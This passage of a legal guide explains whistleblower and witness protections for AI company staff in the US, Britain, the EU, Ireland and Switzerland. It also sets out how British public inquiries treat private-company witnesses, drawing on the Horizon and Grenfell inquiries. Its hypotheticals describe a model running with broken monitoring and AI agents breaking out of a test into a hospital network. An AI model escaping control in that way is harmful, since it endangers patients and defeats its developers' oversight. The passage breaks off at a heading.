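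The witness-tampering law, section 1512, can apply before a witness testifies. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Processes* lists federal courts and Congress among the proceedings the law covers, and the Third Circuit's model jury instructions, *Obstruction of Justice*, state that the proceeding need not have begun. A company's lawyer might, for example, write to former staff a week before a hearing to remind them of their confidentiality agreements. In *Arthur Andersen v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court held that corrupt persuasion requires awareness of wrongdoing, so a lawyer who sincerely believes that the agreements apply is probably safe. A lawyer who knows that they can't prevent testimony, and threatens the witnesses' equity to keep them away, may be committing a crime.

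The last law in the table lets the witness sue for damages. In *Haddle v. Garrison* (1998), the Supreme Court allowed a claim by a man who said his employers had conspired to fire him for obeying a federal grand jury's subpoena, even though they could otherwise have dismissed him at any time. Courts disagree about whether managers of the same company can "conspire" with one another, so a claim is uncertain when no outsider took part.

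Employment law fills some of these gaps for current staff. California's section 1102.5 also protects testimony before a public body, but not testimony about dangers that break no law. An older Californian rule may protect that testimony. In the 1950s, a state legislative committee subpoenaed Peter Petermann, a union official. He said that his superior told him to lie, that he told the truth, and that the union dismissed him the next day. In *Petermann v. Teamsters* (1959), an appeal court held that firing someone for refusing to commit perjury violates public policy. A researcher fired for truthful testimony about a lawful danger could reasonably argue that the same principle protects her.

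### Why a willing witness may want a subpoena

A witness who is willing to testify can ask the committee to compel her, which lawyers call a friendly subpoena. The subpoena mainly protects her against claims that she broke a confidentiality agreement, since many of these agreements make an exception for disclosures that the law requires. For example, the arbitrator's warning to Sarah Wynn-Williams concerned informal talks with legislators, not answers under subpoena. A subpoena also makes it harder for the company to portray the witness as a disgruntled volunteer.

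A subpoena also has drawbacks for the witness. She can't change her mind about testifying, and she must answer every relevant question, including ones about her own mistakes. She is safest if she says only what the committee asks for, because the subpoena doesn't compel her to speak to reporters. Her confidentiality agreement may require her to notify the company first, which gives it time to object. If she hopes for an SEC whistleblower award, she should file her report before any authority subpoenas her.

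A subpoena may not protect a witness from a court order that already forbids her to speak. Jeffrey Wigand, a former head of research at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, had signed a confidentiality agreement. In November 1995, lawyers for Mississippi, which was suing the tobacco industry, called him to a deposition. The company obtained a Kentucky court order to keep him quiet. He testified anyway, at the risk of jail for contempt when he returned home to Kentucky. The company dropped its case against him in 1997 as part of an industry settlement. A witness under such an order needs her lawyer to get it lifted or changed before she testifies.

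The lawmakers most eager to hear from AI insiders have so far been unable to issue subpoenas. In August House Democrats asked the Republican speaker for public hearings on what caused the recent incidents, whether companies had been negligent, and what regulation would prevent a repeat (Stanciuc 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). Democrats take over the committees in January 2027 and are expected to hold hearings. An insider's lawyer can approach the incoming chairs' staff now, but should ask when each committee will adopt its rules. The Senate Commerce Committee still hadn't agreed on its rules by late June 2025, almost six months into the current Congress, apparently because members disagreed about letting the chair issue subpoenas alone.

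## Which laws protect AI company staff in Britain and the European Union?

American whistleblower laws seldom protect people who work abroad, even if their employer is American. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have staff in London, Dublin and Zurich, and these employees' protection depends mainly on the law of the country where they work.

The tester in the earlier example, who discovers that a powerful internal model is running while its monitoring software is broken, generally has to point to a broken rule or a possible catastrophe if she works in San Francisco. In London she only has to reasonably believe that someone is in danger, but she may lose her case if her report was only a secondary reason for her dismissal. In an EU country her employer has to disprove the connection between her report and her dismissal, but the EU's minimum rules cover only breaches of EU law.

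| | California | Britain | EU minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the danger break a law? | Usually, unless it threatens a catastrophe | No | It must breach EU law or defeat its purpose |
| Are contractors covered? | Generally not | Mostly | Yes |
| Which outside bodies can she tell? | Government agencies | Bodies on an official list, and MPs | National authorities and the EU's AI Office |
| Can she tell a journalist? | No explicit protection | Under strict conditions | If the authorities fail to act, or the danger is imminent |
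| How strong must the link to her dismissal be? | A contributing factor | The main reason | The law presumes it |
| What can she win? | Lost pay and legal fees | Uncapped losses, but seldom legal fees | Full compensation under national law |

### In Britain, a danger is enough

The main British statute is the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, which Parliament amended through the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. It applies in England, Scotland and Wales, and Northern Ireland has a similar law. A worker's disclosure qualifies if she reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to show one of the following:

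- a criminal offence;
- a breach of a legal obligation;
- a miscarriage of justice;
- danger to the health or safety of any individual;
- damage to the environment;
- deliberate concealment of any of these.

Parliament added sexual harassment to the list of reportable wrongdoing in April 2026, according to the Institute of Directors' *Employment Rights Act Policy explainer whistleblowing law changes, April 2026* (2026). The wrongdoing can happen anywhere in the world, so a tester in London can report wrongdoing involving a model that runs on servers in Texas.

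The fourth item gives her a clear advantage over her colleague in San Francisco, because she doesn't have to show a broken promise in a safety framework or a risk of 50 deaths. But the danger must already exist or be likely, and the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains "likely" as "more probable than not". An employer could reply that a disaster with a 1% chance isn't likely. The tester's best answer is that the Act requires people to be likely to be *endangered*, not likely to be hurt. An unmonitored model that can break into hospital networks arguably endangers patients today. She should therefore describe what this model can do now and avoid forecasts about future ones.

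The worker also needs to convey information, not merely an accusation. "The monitoring has been down since Monday and the model still has network access" is much safer than "management doesn't care about safety", although Lewis Silkin notes that the courts have become more generous about this. The Act doesn't protect everything a worker does to prove her point. In 2006 the Court of Appeal ruled against a teacher who had hacked into his school's computer system to show that it was insecure. An AI engineer who exploits a flaw in the test environment to show that it exists could also go unprotected.

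Agency workers and many contractors have the same protection as employees, apart from the special rules on dismissal. When an outside firm supplies a tester to a developer, the developer can count as her employer if it largely sets the terms of her work.

### Whom she can tell

The conditions become stricter the further the information travels.

| Recipient | What the worker must show, besides a qualifying disclosure |
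|---|---|
| Her lawyer (section 43D) | She was obtaining legal advice |
| Her employer (43C) | Nothing more |
| A "prescribed person", an official body on a government list (43F) | She reasonably believes that the matter is within the body's remit and that what she says is substantially true |
| Anyone else, including a journalist (43G) | She reasonably believes it is substantially true, isn't acting for personal gain, and acts reasonably. She must also have told her employer or a prescribed person already, or reasonably fear retaliation, or, where no prescribed person exists, reasonably fear a cover-up |
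| Anyone else, if the failure is "exceptionally serious" (43H) | As under 43G, but without the last set of conditions |

The Act doesn't define "exceptionally serious". The government's guidance, *Whistleblowing for prescribed persons*, leaves the question to tribunals and courts, case by case. A model that has escaped its developer's control seems likely to qualify, and broken monitoring seems less likely to. The tester would be unwise to rely on 43H if she has time to email her manager first, because that email satisfies one of the alternative conditions in 43G. If the manager does nothing, the tester can also argue more easily that going further was reasonable.

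Staff who talk to outside evaluators may be better off in Britain than in California. Under British law, when an employer authorises a procedure for reporting to someone outside the company, a report made under that procedure counts as a report to the employer. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR, so a London employee who told METR about a danger could argue that she had used an authorised procedure. An informal Signal message to a friend at METR probably wouldn't qualify.

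Under section 43J, a contract is void to the extent that it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. This covers exit agreements as well as employment contracts. It doesn't protect general criticism of the company, so a former employee who calls her old employer reckless without disclosing any information still risks a claim.

### Which official body would take an AI report?

No body on the official list, *Whistleblowing*, specifically covers AI safety. The closest match is the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace safety regulator, whose remit includes dangers to the public from work activities. Local councils have a similar remit and usually enforce safety law in offices. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in King's Cross, so Camden Council's inspectors could end up handling a report about one of its models.

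Among other regulators, the Information Commissioner deals with personal data, Ofcom with online services that the Online Safety Act regulates, and the Competition and Markets Authority with harm to consumers. A worker can also tell her MP about any matter on the list, so an MP is a sensible choice if she isn't sure which regulator is right.

The AI Security Institute, the public body best able to judge the tester's report, isn't on the list. Telling the institute therefore counts as telling "anyone else", unless her employer has authorised it. The government could easily add it. On 1 May 2026 it laid an order before Parliament to add the regulator of private security firms, and the order took effect on 2 June, according to the Security Industry Authority's *Greater protection for whistleblowing to the SIA now in place* (2026). But the institute can't make a company do anything. AIWI's *AI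 Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) argues that an agency with the power to act on reports matters as much as protection for the people who make them, and Britain doesn't yet have one for AI. In August, ITPro's *Reports* described signs that the government might consider regulating AI.

### What a tribunal can do

A worker who suffers retaliation must contact Acas, the public conciliation service, before taking her claim to an employment tribunal. The time limit is three months less a day from the dismissal or other harm. The Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for extending this to six months, but she should work to the shorter limit unless a lawyer confirms that the longer one applies.

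A dismissed employee can also ask for interim relief, which continues her pay until the tribunal decides the case. She has only seven days to apply and must show a good prospect of winning. If she gets the order and later loses, she normally keeps the money. The order might also keep her equity vesting, though an employer would probably argue that the shares come from its American parent under a separate plan. Few people apply, perhaps because a week is little time to find a lawyer and assemble the evidence.

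Compensation for a whistleblowing dismissal has no upper limit, which matters when most of a worker's loss may be equity. A tribunal can reduce the award by up to 25% if the worker acted in bad faith, but she is still protected.

A whistleblower's claim is weakest on causation. In Britain, a tester who is dismissed after making a report and missing two deadlines loses her claim if the missed deadlines were the main reason, even if the report also contributed. If she has worked there for less than two years, she normally has to prove the main reason herself. For lesser harm, such as being taken off a project, the report only needs to have materially influenced the decision. A retaliatory demotion can therefore be easier to prove than a retaliatory dismissal.

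A company that gives a false reason for dismissing a whistleblower may still be liable. In *Royal Mail v Jhuti* (2019), a manager invented performance problems after an employee raised concerns, and another manager, who believed the claims, dismissed her. The Supreme Court held that the real reason for the dismissal was her disclosure.

Success rates for whistleblowing claims vary widely by measure. Grant Thornton's *Understanding the Effectiveness of the Whistleblowing Framework in Great Britain* (2025), a study for the government, cites estimates that between 3% and 21% of claimants win redress. It also calculates that 38% of whistleblowing claims closed in the employee's favour between 2014 and 2021, against 42% for all types of claim. The 3% to 21% range covers only people who went all the way to a judgment, while the 38% covers claims however they ended. Neither is a good guide to an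 individual AI researcher's chances, but the 3% alone needn't deter someone with a good case.

The cost of a claim may put her off. Legal aid doesn't cover these claims unless they also involve discrimination, and the winner usually can't recover her legal fees. One whistleblower told Grant Thornton's researchers that an insurer wouldn't help without an assessment of the claim's merits. The whistleblower said the assessment was expensive and nobody could do it properly until the company had finished its slow internal grievance process. A worker who loses, though, seldom has to pay the employer's legal fees.

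British law also does little to protect whistleblowers who are looking for a new job. A rival laboratory can generally reject an applicant because she blew the whistle elsewhere, a gap that the whistleblowing charity Protect complains about. Because so few companies build the most advanced models, these rejections could harm her more than the dismissal.

### Reforms that haven't happened

The Labour MP Gareth Snell introduced the Office of the Whistleblower Bill, which would have created an independent office to set standards, direct investigations and order redress for whistleblowers (UK Parliament's *Office of the Whistleblower Bill*). Workers could have gone to the office as well as a tribunal. The bill was in the 2024–26 session and is no longer before Parliament, according to Parallel Parliament's *Office of the Whistleblower Bill 2024-26*.

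In January 2026 Protect (2026) used the debate on a bill about officials' duty of candour to argue for stronger whistleblower protection. The government has so far preferred narrower changes, such as adding to the list of prescribed bodies. WhistleblowersUK, a campaign group, reports that the tax authority now offers informants 10–30% of the money recovered in large cases and that the competition regulator pays up to £250,000 for information on cartels, but neither scheme covers warnings about AI safety.

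### The EU's whistleblower directive

Directive 2019/1937 sets minimum rules that every EU country must write into its own law. Britain left before the deadline and never adopted them. The Directive covers employees, contractors, shareholders, volunteers and former staff, and people who learned of a breach while applying for a job. It also protects colleagues and relatives whom an employer might punish in the reporter's place.

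Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, but a worker may go straight to a public authority instead. Whichever receives the report must normally acknowledge it within seven days and, within three months, tell her what it has done about it, though an authority can take six months in justified cases. She may go public if the authority fails to act in time, if the danger to the public is imminent or manifest, or if going to the authority would probably bring retaliation or achieve nothing.

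The Directive is stronger than American law in three main ways. First, once a worker shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the court must presume that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves that it had duly justified grounds. This would help the tester who had missed two deadlines, since she wouldn't have to show how much her report had influenced the employer's decision.

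The Directive also protects a whistleblower from liability for how she got her information, unless getting it was a crime in itself, such as hacking. Its preamble gives examples of protected conduct, including copying documents against company rules and reading a co-worker's emails. But she still needs reasonable grounds to think that her disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach, so copying as indiscriminate as Mary Cafasso's at General Dynamics might not be protected in the EU either.

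She can't sign away these rights, even in an arbitration agreement. If the company sues her for breach of confidentiality or defamation, she can rely on her report to have the case dismissed.

Article 20 of the EU Whistleblower Directive requires countries to ensure that whistleblowers can get independent information and advice free of charge. In the Netherlands, a public body called the House for Whistleblowers gives this advice. Countries must also provide legal aid in criminal cases and in cross-border civil cases, under the EU's general rules on legal aid. For an ordinary dismissal claim at home, legal aid depends on national law and often on income, so a well-paid engineer may get free advice but still have to pay for her own lawyer. Countries can choose whether to offer financial and psychological support.

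### Breaches of the AI Act

The Directive originally covered fields such as product safety, consumer protection and data protection. Article 87 of the AI Act extends it to breaches of that Act (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*). The extension took effect on 2 August 2026, the date the European Commission had given (eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the Act, known as the "AI omnibus", which mainly delay the duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and appear to leave the Article 87 date unchanged.

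Protection is less certain for people who reported before August. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, argued that older product safety rules might already protect some of them (Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*).

AI company staff have been able to use the AI Office's reporting tool since it opened in November 2025. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable general-purpose models. Anyone with a professional connection to a developer can report in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving a name (European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The office aims to confirm receipt within seven working days and to tell the reporter within fourteen whether it can handle the case. An anonymous reporter whose employer later identifies her has the same legal protection as someone who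 gave her name.

It is harder to say whether the tester's report concerns a breach of the Act. The Act regulates models that companies put on the EU market, and its preamble generally leaves out a model that a company uses only for internal processes. A developer could therefore argue that the AI Office has no authority over its unreleased model. The tester could reply that the Act's safety duties for the most capable models cover risks from development as well as use, especially if the company built the model from a released one or planned to sell it. According to METR's *Frontier AI regulations*, these duties generally begin at 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

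She keeps her protection even if she loses that argument, as long as she had reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true and fell within the Directive's scope. She should explain in her report why she thinks the AI Act applies, and mention any plan to release the model.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have also signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which includes whistleblower protections, according to METR. The Code is voluntary and gives employees no legal claim of their own, but a company that ignored it would have to explain itself to the AI Office.

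Protection may also depend on national law, because a directive binds governments and generally binds private employers only through the national law that implements it. If a country's whistleblower law doesn't mention the AI Act, an employer may argue that reports under the Act aren't yet covered. An employee would answer that Article 87 of the Act applies directly because the Act is a regulation.

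She might avoid the problem altogether in Ireland. The Irish statute protects reports of danger to anyone's health or safety, as the British one does, and also presumes retaliation. A worker who is unfairly dismissed can be awarded up to five years' pay. Dublin may be the safest place for the tester among those where the large American developers have offices.

### Staff in London or Zurich with a Californian employer

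An employee who ordinarily works in London can usually bring a claim in a British tribunal, even if her contract names Californian law or requires arbitration in San Francisco. Her formal employer is often a British subsidiary, which makes an award easier to collect. Managers who retaliate can be personally liable too, but a 2019 Court of Appeal ruling suggests that a tribunal may have no power over a manager who works abroad.

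The main risk is choosing the wrong recipient. California's attorney general, the SEC and the AI Office aren't on the British list. The London tester may write to any of them, but she then has to meet the stricter conditions of section 43G. Those conditions could be harder to meet if she hopes for an SEC reward, because her employer could say that she acted for personal gain. Digital Watch notes that American regulators accept tips from overseas but have limited power to protect the people who send them. If she first reports the danger to her manager and to the Health and Safety Executive or her MP, she will have made a protected disclosure under British law before she writes to anyone abroad.

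Switzerland is outside the EU, so the Directive doesn't protect a tester in Zurich. The Swiss parliament rejected a whistleblower law in 2020, so general employment law still applies. The courts expect a worker to go to her employer first, then to the authorities, and to the public only as a last resort. A dismissal in retaliation for a justified report is wrongful but still valid, so she can't get her job back, and compensation is limited to six months' pay. To claim it, she must object in writing before her notice period ends and sue within 180 days of leaving.

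Under Swiss criminal law, passing a business secret to a foreign authority or company can be an offence, a risk the London tester doesn't face in this form. The AI Office and California's attorney general are both foreign authorities. The AI Office's tool would accept her report, but its promise of confidentiality is no defence to a Swiss prosecution. She should see a Swiss lawyer before sending technical details to Brussels or California.

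## How does a British public inquiry treat witnesses from a private company?

A British public inquiry can compel an insider in London to give evidence under threat of prison, but not her colleague in San Francisco. Ministers set up inquiries into events that have alarmed the public, such as a fatal fire or a series of wrongful convictions. The chair, often a retired judge, establishes what happened and recommends changes, but can't convict anyone or award damages. Inquiries with legal powers mostly operate under the *Inquiries Act 2005* and the Inquiry Rules 2006.

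Suppose an American developer's AI agents break out of a test and into a British hospital's network, and the health secretary orders an inquiry. The engineer who approved the test with the open route works in the company's London office. Her manager, who refused to move the release date, works in San Francisco.

### From the first letter to the hearing

The engineer will first receive a written request for a statement, which rule 9 of *The Inquiry Rules 2006* requires the panel to send to anyone it plans to take evidence from. The request describes the matters to cover, often in a long list of questions. In August 2022, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry sent 56 questions to Gareth Jenkins, a retired engineer at the technology company Fujitsu. The inquiry examined how the Post Office had prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters, the people who run its branches, using data from Fujitsu's faulty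 accounting software, Horizon. By the time Jenkins testified almost two years later, he had made five statements totalling about 400 pages. The last, made the day before he testified, was three pages of corrections.

The written statement deserves most of the lawyer's time because the inquiry publishes it and treats all of it as evidence, while questions at the hearing cover only parts of it.

The engineer can legally decline a rule 9 request. The chair can then serve a section 21 notice, which orders her to write a statement, hand over documents or attend a hearing. She may object that she cannot comply or that the demand is unreasonable. The chair rules on the objection and must consider how important the information is. The engineer then has 14 days to ask a court to review the decision.

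A witness who wants to help may also prefer a formal notice. According to the official notes to the *Inquiries Act 2005*, some people who are willing to give information will ask the chair to compel them because they are worried about the consequences, for example if they would be breaking a confidence. A notice issued at the witness's request is the British equivalent of a friendly subpoena. The engineer's confidentiality agreement gives her no right to refuse, because she can withhold only what she could withhold from a civil court, and English courts can order witnesses to reveal confidential information.

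Ignoring a notice without a reasonable excuse is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to £1,000, prison or both. The Act sets the maximum sentence in England at 51 weeks, but according to the official notes on its offences, the limit stays at six months until another law takes effect. In England, only the chair can start a prosecution. The chair can instead ask the High Court to enforce the notice, and a witness who defies the court's order could get a longer sentence for contempt. In 2024 Johnny Mercer, then a government minister, refused to tell an inquiry who had given him information about alleged unlawful killings by British special forces in Afghanistan. The law firm Kingsley Napley noted that he could face jail, so wanting to protect sources may not count as a reasonable excuse.

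The Act also makes it a crime to intentionally conceal or destroy a relevant document, or to do anything intended to keep evidence from the inquiry. If the manager told the engineer to leave his messages out of her statement, he could be committing this offence even though nobody had served a notice on either of them.

### What she may withhold

Under section 22, a witness in an inquiry has the same privileges as a witness in a civil court. These protect the engineer's conversations with her own lawyer, but in England they often don't protect her interview with the company's lawyers. The inquiry may therefore be able to compare what she told them in the first days after the breach with her statement to the inquiry.

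She may also refuse to answer a question if the answer could incriminate her. In English civil law, this right covers only offences under UK law. If she fears prosecution in California, she can ask the chair to take that into account, but she has no right to refuse.

The engineer has to answer only what the inquiry asks. Her employer might eventually have to do more, because a proposed duty of candour could apply to private companies that supply software to public bodies, according to Mondaq's *The Hillsborough Law Bill*.

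### Documents and questioning

Before the hearing, the inquiry's lawyers send the witness the documents they expect to ask about, and she needs time to read them. Jenkins was due to testify on 6 July 2023, but he received many new documents in the week before. On the evening of 5 July the chair, Sir Wyn Williams, decided that questioning him about them would be unfair and postponed his evidence for the second time. The Act requires a chair to act fairly, so an engineer who receives a year of test logs a few days before testifying should also ask for a postponement.

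A witness normally takes an oath or affirms. Counsel to the inquiry, a barrister who works for the chair, asks most of the questions, and lawyers for the company or the victims need permission to ask their own. The witness's own lawyer can attend and intervene. Deborah French, a former sales manager at Arconic, which made the cladding on Grenfell Tower, testified by video in 2021. She had to confirm that she was alone and had no documents or phone with her. The chair also told her not to discuss her evidence with anyone until she had finished, including overnight (the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Day 87* (2021)).

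Counsel can question witnesses bluntly, even though they aren't trying to win a case. In Jenkins's first session, the barrister read him a High Court judge's findings about the software and asked whether the judge had got it wrong. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024) transcript, Jenkins wouldn't say the judge was wrong, but insisted that the systems had worked well on the whole.

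### Warning letters

The panel can't explicitly or significantly criticise someone in its report unless it has first sent that person a warning letter and given them a reasonable chance to respond. The letter must set out the criticism, the facts behind it and the evidence for those facts. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Protocol for Warning Letters*, this right extends to people who never gave evidence. The panel can therefore send the manager in San Francisco a letter and criticise him even if he never speaks to the inquiry.

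Warning letters are confidential. The Lampard Inquiry, which is examining the deaths of mental health patients in Essex, allows recipients to show the letter to their recognised legal representative, the lawyer who formally acts for them in the inquiry. They need the chair's permission to show it to anyone else, so the engineer shouldn't forward her letter to her manager or the legal department. But if the company's lawyer also represents her, that lawyer will learn exactly what criticisms she faces.

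*The Inquiry Rules 2006* require the panel to ignore whether anyone has received a warning letter when it weighs the evidence, so a letter doesn't mean that the panel has made up its mind.

### Core participants and their lawyers

Some people and organisations become core participants, which gives them formal standing in the inquiry. In a judgment from Judiciary NI (2024), which publishes the decisions of Northern Ireland's courts, the judge sets out what a chair must consider:

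- whether the person played, or may have played, a direct and significant role in the events;
- whether they have a significant interest in an important aspect of them;
- whether they may face explicit or significant criticism.

Core participants usually see the evidence in advance. They can propose questions and make opening and closing statements, and they receive the report shortly before publication. The inquiry cannot make someone a core participant without their consent. The engineer would probably qualify because she approved the test, and the status would be worth having if she expects others to blame her. If she is only one of several people who saw the alarms go off, an ordinary witness's smaller bundle of documents will probably be enough. Her employer would almost certainly be a core participant, so its lawyers would read most of her evidence before the public did.

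A witness from the company can choose her own lawyer, whom the chair must recognise. However, the chair must make core participants share one lawyer if their interests are similar, they are likely to rely on similar facts, and sharing is fair and proper. An engineer who says the deadline left no time for a safety review isn't relying on similar facts to a manager who says the engineer skipped it. The engineer should explain this to the chair in writing before the chair groups all the company's staff together.

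### Public money for legal fees

Section 40 lets the chair pay for a witness's lawyer, within conditions that the responsible minister sets. The Nottingham Inquiry concerns the killing of three people in the city in 2023. Its *Costs protocol relating to legal representation at public expense* (2025) sets the following modest maximum rates.

| Lawyer | Maximum per hour |
|---|---|
| Leading barrister, or solicitor doing that work | £180–£200 |
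| Junior barrister, or solicitor doing that work | £100 |
| Solicitor with more than eight years' experience | £150 |
| Solicitor or legal executive with more than four years' experience | £125 |
| Other solicitors and legal executives | £100 |
| Trainees and paralegals | £75 |

Each lawyer can claim for up to 40 hours a week, or in exceptional cases 60 during the hearings and the eight weeks before them. Travel counts towards the limit, and the inquiry pays half the usual rate for it. The inquiry doesn't normally pay for work that a lawyer did before the award, and lawyers need written permission to investigate for themselves or commission an expert. The inquiry can compensate a witness for lost time only if she loses money, so a contractor would benefit more than a salaried engineer.

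At these rates, an experienced solicitor would charge at most £3,000 for the 20 hours of work that the test operator needed in the earlier American example. Commercial firms in London commonly charge several times as much, and some won't work for less. A solicitor at the top rate and a junior barrister, each working 40 hours a week for the engineer, would together cost £10,000 a week.

An engineer from a large AI developer may not get any public funding for her legal costs. The Nottingham Inquiry's conditions generally rule out awards to "substantial bodies", which a large AI developer clearly is, and to anyone who could reasonably expect such a body to pay. An inquiry under the Northern Ireland Secretary also uses a means test, according to its *Costs Protocol* (2026), and a well-paid engineer might fail it.

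A former employee has a better chance of public funding if her old employer refuses to pay. She should get the refusal in writing and attach it to her application. A current employee could argue that her conflict with the company is one of the "special circumstances" that justify public funding. The inquiry's solicitor must tell the chair about possible conflicts between an applicant and other parties, so the argument would at least reach the chair, who decides.

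### Lawsuits, secrets and retaliation

Under section 37, a witness has the same protection from defamation claims as a witness in court. It covers her written statement as well as her answers, so the manager can't sue her for writing that he knew about the open route. The protection doesn't extend to repeating the allegation to a reporter outside the building.

Section 37 doesn't mention breach of confidence. A witness who answers a section 21 notice has a strong defence to such a claim because the law required her to speak, but she takes more of a risk if she volunteers a description of the model's architecture.

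The chair can protect secrets with a restriction order, which limits who may attend a hearing or see a document. Before making one, the chair must consider factors including any confidentiality conditions attached to the information and the harm from disclosing commercially sensitive material. Chairs also use these orders to hide witnesses' names. An order can still give the other parties' lawyers access. In the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Application for restriction order by the Metropolitan Police Service* (2023), the police sought restrictions on their interviews with Jenkins and another Fujitsu employee, Anne Chambers. Lawyers who had signed confidentiality undertakings read the interviews and argued about them at a closed hearing. The same method would suit an inquiry that needed to examine how an AI model worked.

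Restrictions on publication last indefinitely unless the order sets an end date, but a minister can relax or revoke them after the inquiry ends. An engineer who wants to stay anonymous should therefore ask the inquiry to keep her name out of documents wherever it can, rather than rely on the order alone.

If a company punishes a witness for testifying, its managers may be committing a crime under the Witnesses (Public Inquiries) Protection Act 1892, which is still in force. The Act covers evidence given to royal commissions, parliamentary committees and statutory inquiries, but not to courts. Anyone who threatens, punishes or harms a witness because of their evidence faces a fine of up to £100 or up to three months in prison, unless the witness gave the evidence in bad faith. The fine is trivial for a company, but a manager would have more reason to fear prison and a criminal record. The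 court can also award the witness compensation for a lost job, wages or status, and the Act sets no upper limit.

It is unclear whether prosecutors have ever used the 1892 Act. They would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the accused punished the witness because of the evidence, so a dismissed witness will usually do better with an employment claim. The Act covers only retaliation for evidence already given. A threat made beforehand would fall under the 2005 Act's offence of preventing evidence from reaching an inquiry.

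### The Grenfell undertakings

A witness who could face prosecution may ask for an undertaking, a promise about how prosecutors will use her evidence. The chair has to request it from the Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, who decides whether giving it is in the public interest.

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry investigated a fire that killed 72 people in London in 2017. In February 2020 the Attorney General promised that prosecutors wouldn't use individuals' oral evidence from the next three parts of the inquiry against them or to decide whether to prosecute them, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Attorney General gives undertaking to Grenfell Tower Inquiry on oral evidence*.

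The promise covered only oral evidence. Prosecutors could still use documents, and could use a witness's oral evidence against a company, according to the Attorney General's Office's *Factsheet on the Attorney General's undertaking to The Grenfell Tower Inquiry*. Several companies then said they would refuse to answer questions, and the Attorney General extended the promise to them so that the inquiry could establish the truth quickly (Attorney General's Office, *Grenfell Undertaking Extension Factsheet*). American use immunity also covers evidence derived from the testimony.

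The undertakings did not prevent prosecutions either. On 30 September 2026 the police said they had asked prosecutors to consider charges against 54 people and 20 companies and organisations over the fire (The Standard, *UK police ask prosecutors to consider manslaughter charges over Grenfell fire*). Prosecutors are due to decide by June 2027.

### Gareth Jenkins's two requests

Jenkins never got an undertaking. He had helped design Horizon, and his evidence was crucial to at least a dozen prosecutions of sub-postmasters, according to the Law Gazette. The police were already investigating him when the inquiry wrote to him. In October 2022 his lawyers said he would refuse to answer most of its questions for fear of incriminating himself, and asked the chair to seek an undertaking.

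The sub-postmasters disagreed about the request. Clients of two law firms opposed it because they feared it would obstruct a prosecution. Most clients of a third firm supported it, to get what they called a "full and unvarnished account". The police didn't object, provided they could still use evidence they derived from his answers.

In the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *In the matter of an undertaking from the Attorney General* (2022), the chair, Sir Wyn Williams, refused to ask for an undertaking that evidence from Gareth Jenkins, a former Fujitsu engineer, would not be used to prosecute him. Williams decided that the inquiry could do its job without one because it already had Jenkins's emails, his old witness statements and his colleagues' evidence. He preferred to wait and see, and suggested that Jenkins might change his mind about answering questions without an undertaking.

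Jenkins answered 19 of the 56 questions in February 2023 and the rest in June. In August he asked for an undertaking again, since the inquiry now wanted to question him about the prosecutions themselves. His lawyers argued that other chairs had become readier to seek undertakings, that a Fujitsu colleague might be too ill to testify, and that Jenkins had been treated unfairly. Counsel to the inquiry and two of the sub-postmasters' law firms opposed the request. Williams refused again in October 2023, in his second ruling titled *In the matter of an undertaking from the Attorney General*. He accepted that Jenkins could give important evidence, but by then he had even more such evidence from other sources. He also held that other chairs' decisions didn't bind him, and that postponing the hearings, though unfortunate, hadn't been unfair.

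Jenkins began four days of evidence on 25 June 2024. Before questioning began, Williams, the chair, reminded him that he could refuse to answer questions that might incriminate him. He had to claim that right each time, and Williams would then rule on the claim. Because Jenkins had no undertaking that his evidence would not be used against him, prosecutors can try to use whatever he said.

An engineer at an AI developer could face the same refusal. Developers log what their agents do, and staff discuss tests in writing, so a chair may well decide that the inquiry doesn't need her evidence. Her lawyer's best argument for an undertaking is that she knows something that isn't in the records, such as what her manager told her in person before the test. The lawyer can name the subject of her evidence without revealing what she would say.

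### The Arconic witnesses who stayed away

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry wanted to question four people from Arconic who lived in France and Germany: Claude Schmidt, the president of its French subsidiary; Claude Wehrle, who ran technical sales support; Peter Froehlich, who managed the cladding product; and Gwenaelle Derrendinger. In March 2020, after the Attorney General had given her undertaking, Arconic said that a French law prevented all its potential witnesses from testifying. This law, the "blocking statute" of 1968, makes it an offence to disclose commercial or technical information for use as evidence in foreign court or administrative proceedings.

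Until that summer a single law firm, DLA Piper, acted for both Arconic and its witnesses, and none of the witnesses had taken independent advice on the statute. In June Arconic arranged separate lawyers for all of them except Schmidt. Two witnesses in Britain, including Deborah French, then agreed to testify. British diplomats spent months asking the French government for assurances. In December the French government replied that the inquiry didn't appear to fall under the statute, but that it couldn't promise nobody would be prosecuted, because only the courts could interpret the criminal law.

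Inside Housing's *Grenfell cladding company witnesses refuse to attend inquiry* reported that two of the four witnesses from Arconic, the cladding company, refused to attend. Schmidt agreed to appear in January 2021, but Wehrle, Froehlich and Derrendinger did not. Their lawyers said that they couldn't advise clients to risk committing a crime. Counsel to the inquiry called the refusal unreasonable, saying the witnesses had not shown a real risk of prosecution. Arconic said that each witness had decided independently, and counsel replied that Arconic had first raised the objection.

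The inquiry sent the three section 21 notices, although it couldn't enforce them in France or Germany. It already had written statements from all three and most of Arconic's documents, which the British police had obtained through a European Investigation Order, a procedure for criminal cases, and passed on. Counsel planned to put many of the unanswered questions to Schmidt. In its 2024 report, the inquiry found that Arconic had deliberately concealed the danger of its cladding, which the company denies. By staying away, the three avoided a few uncomfortable days of questioning but couldn't explain their own emails.

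### An engineer outside Britain's reach

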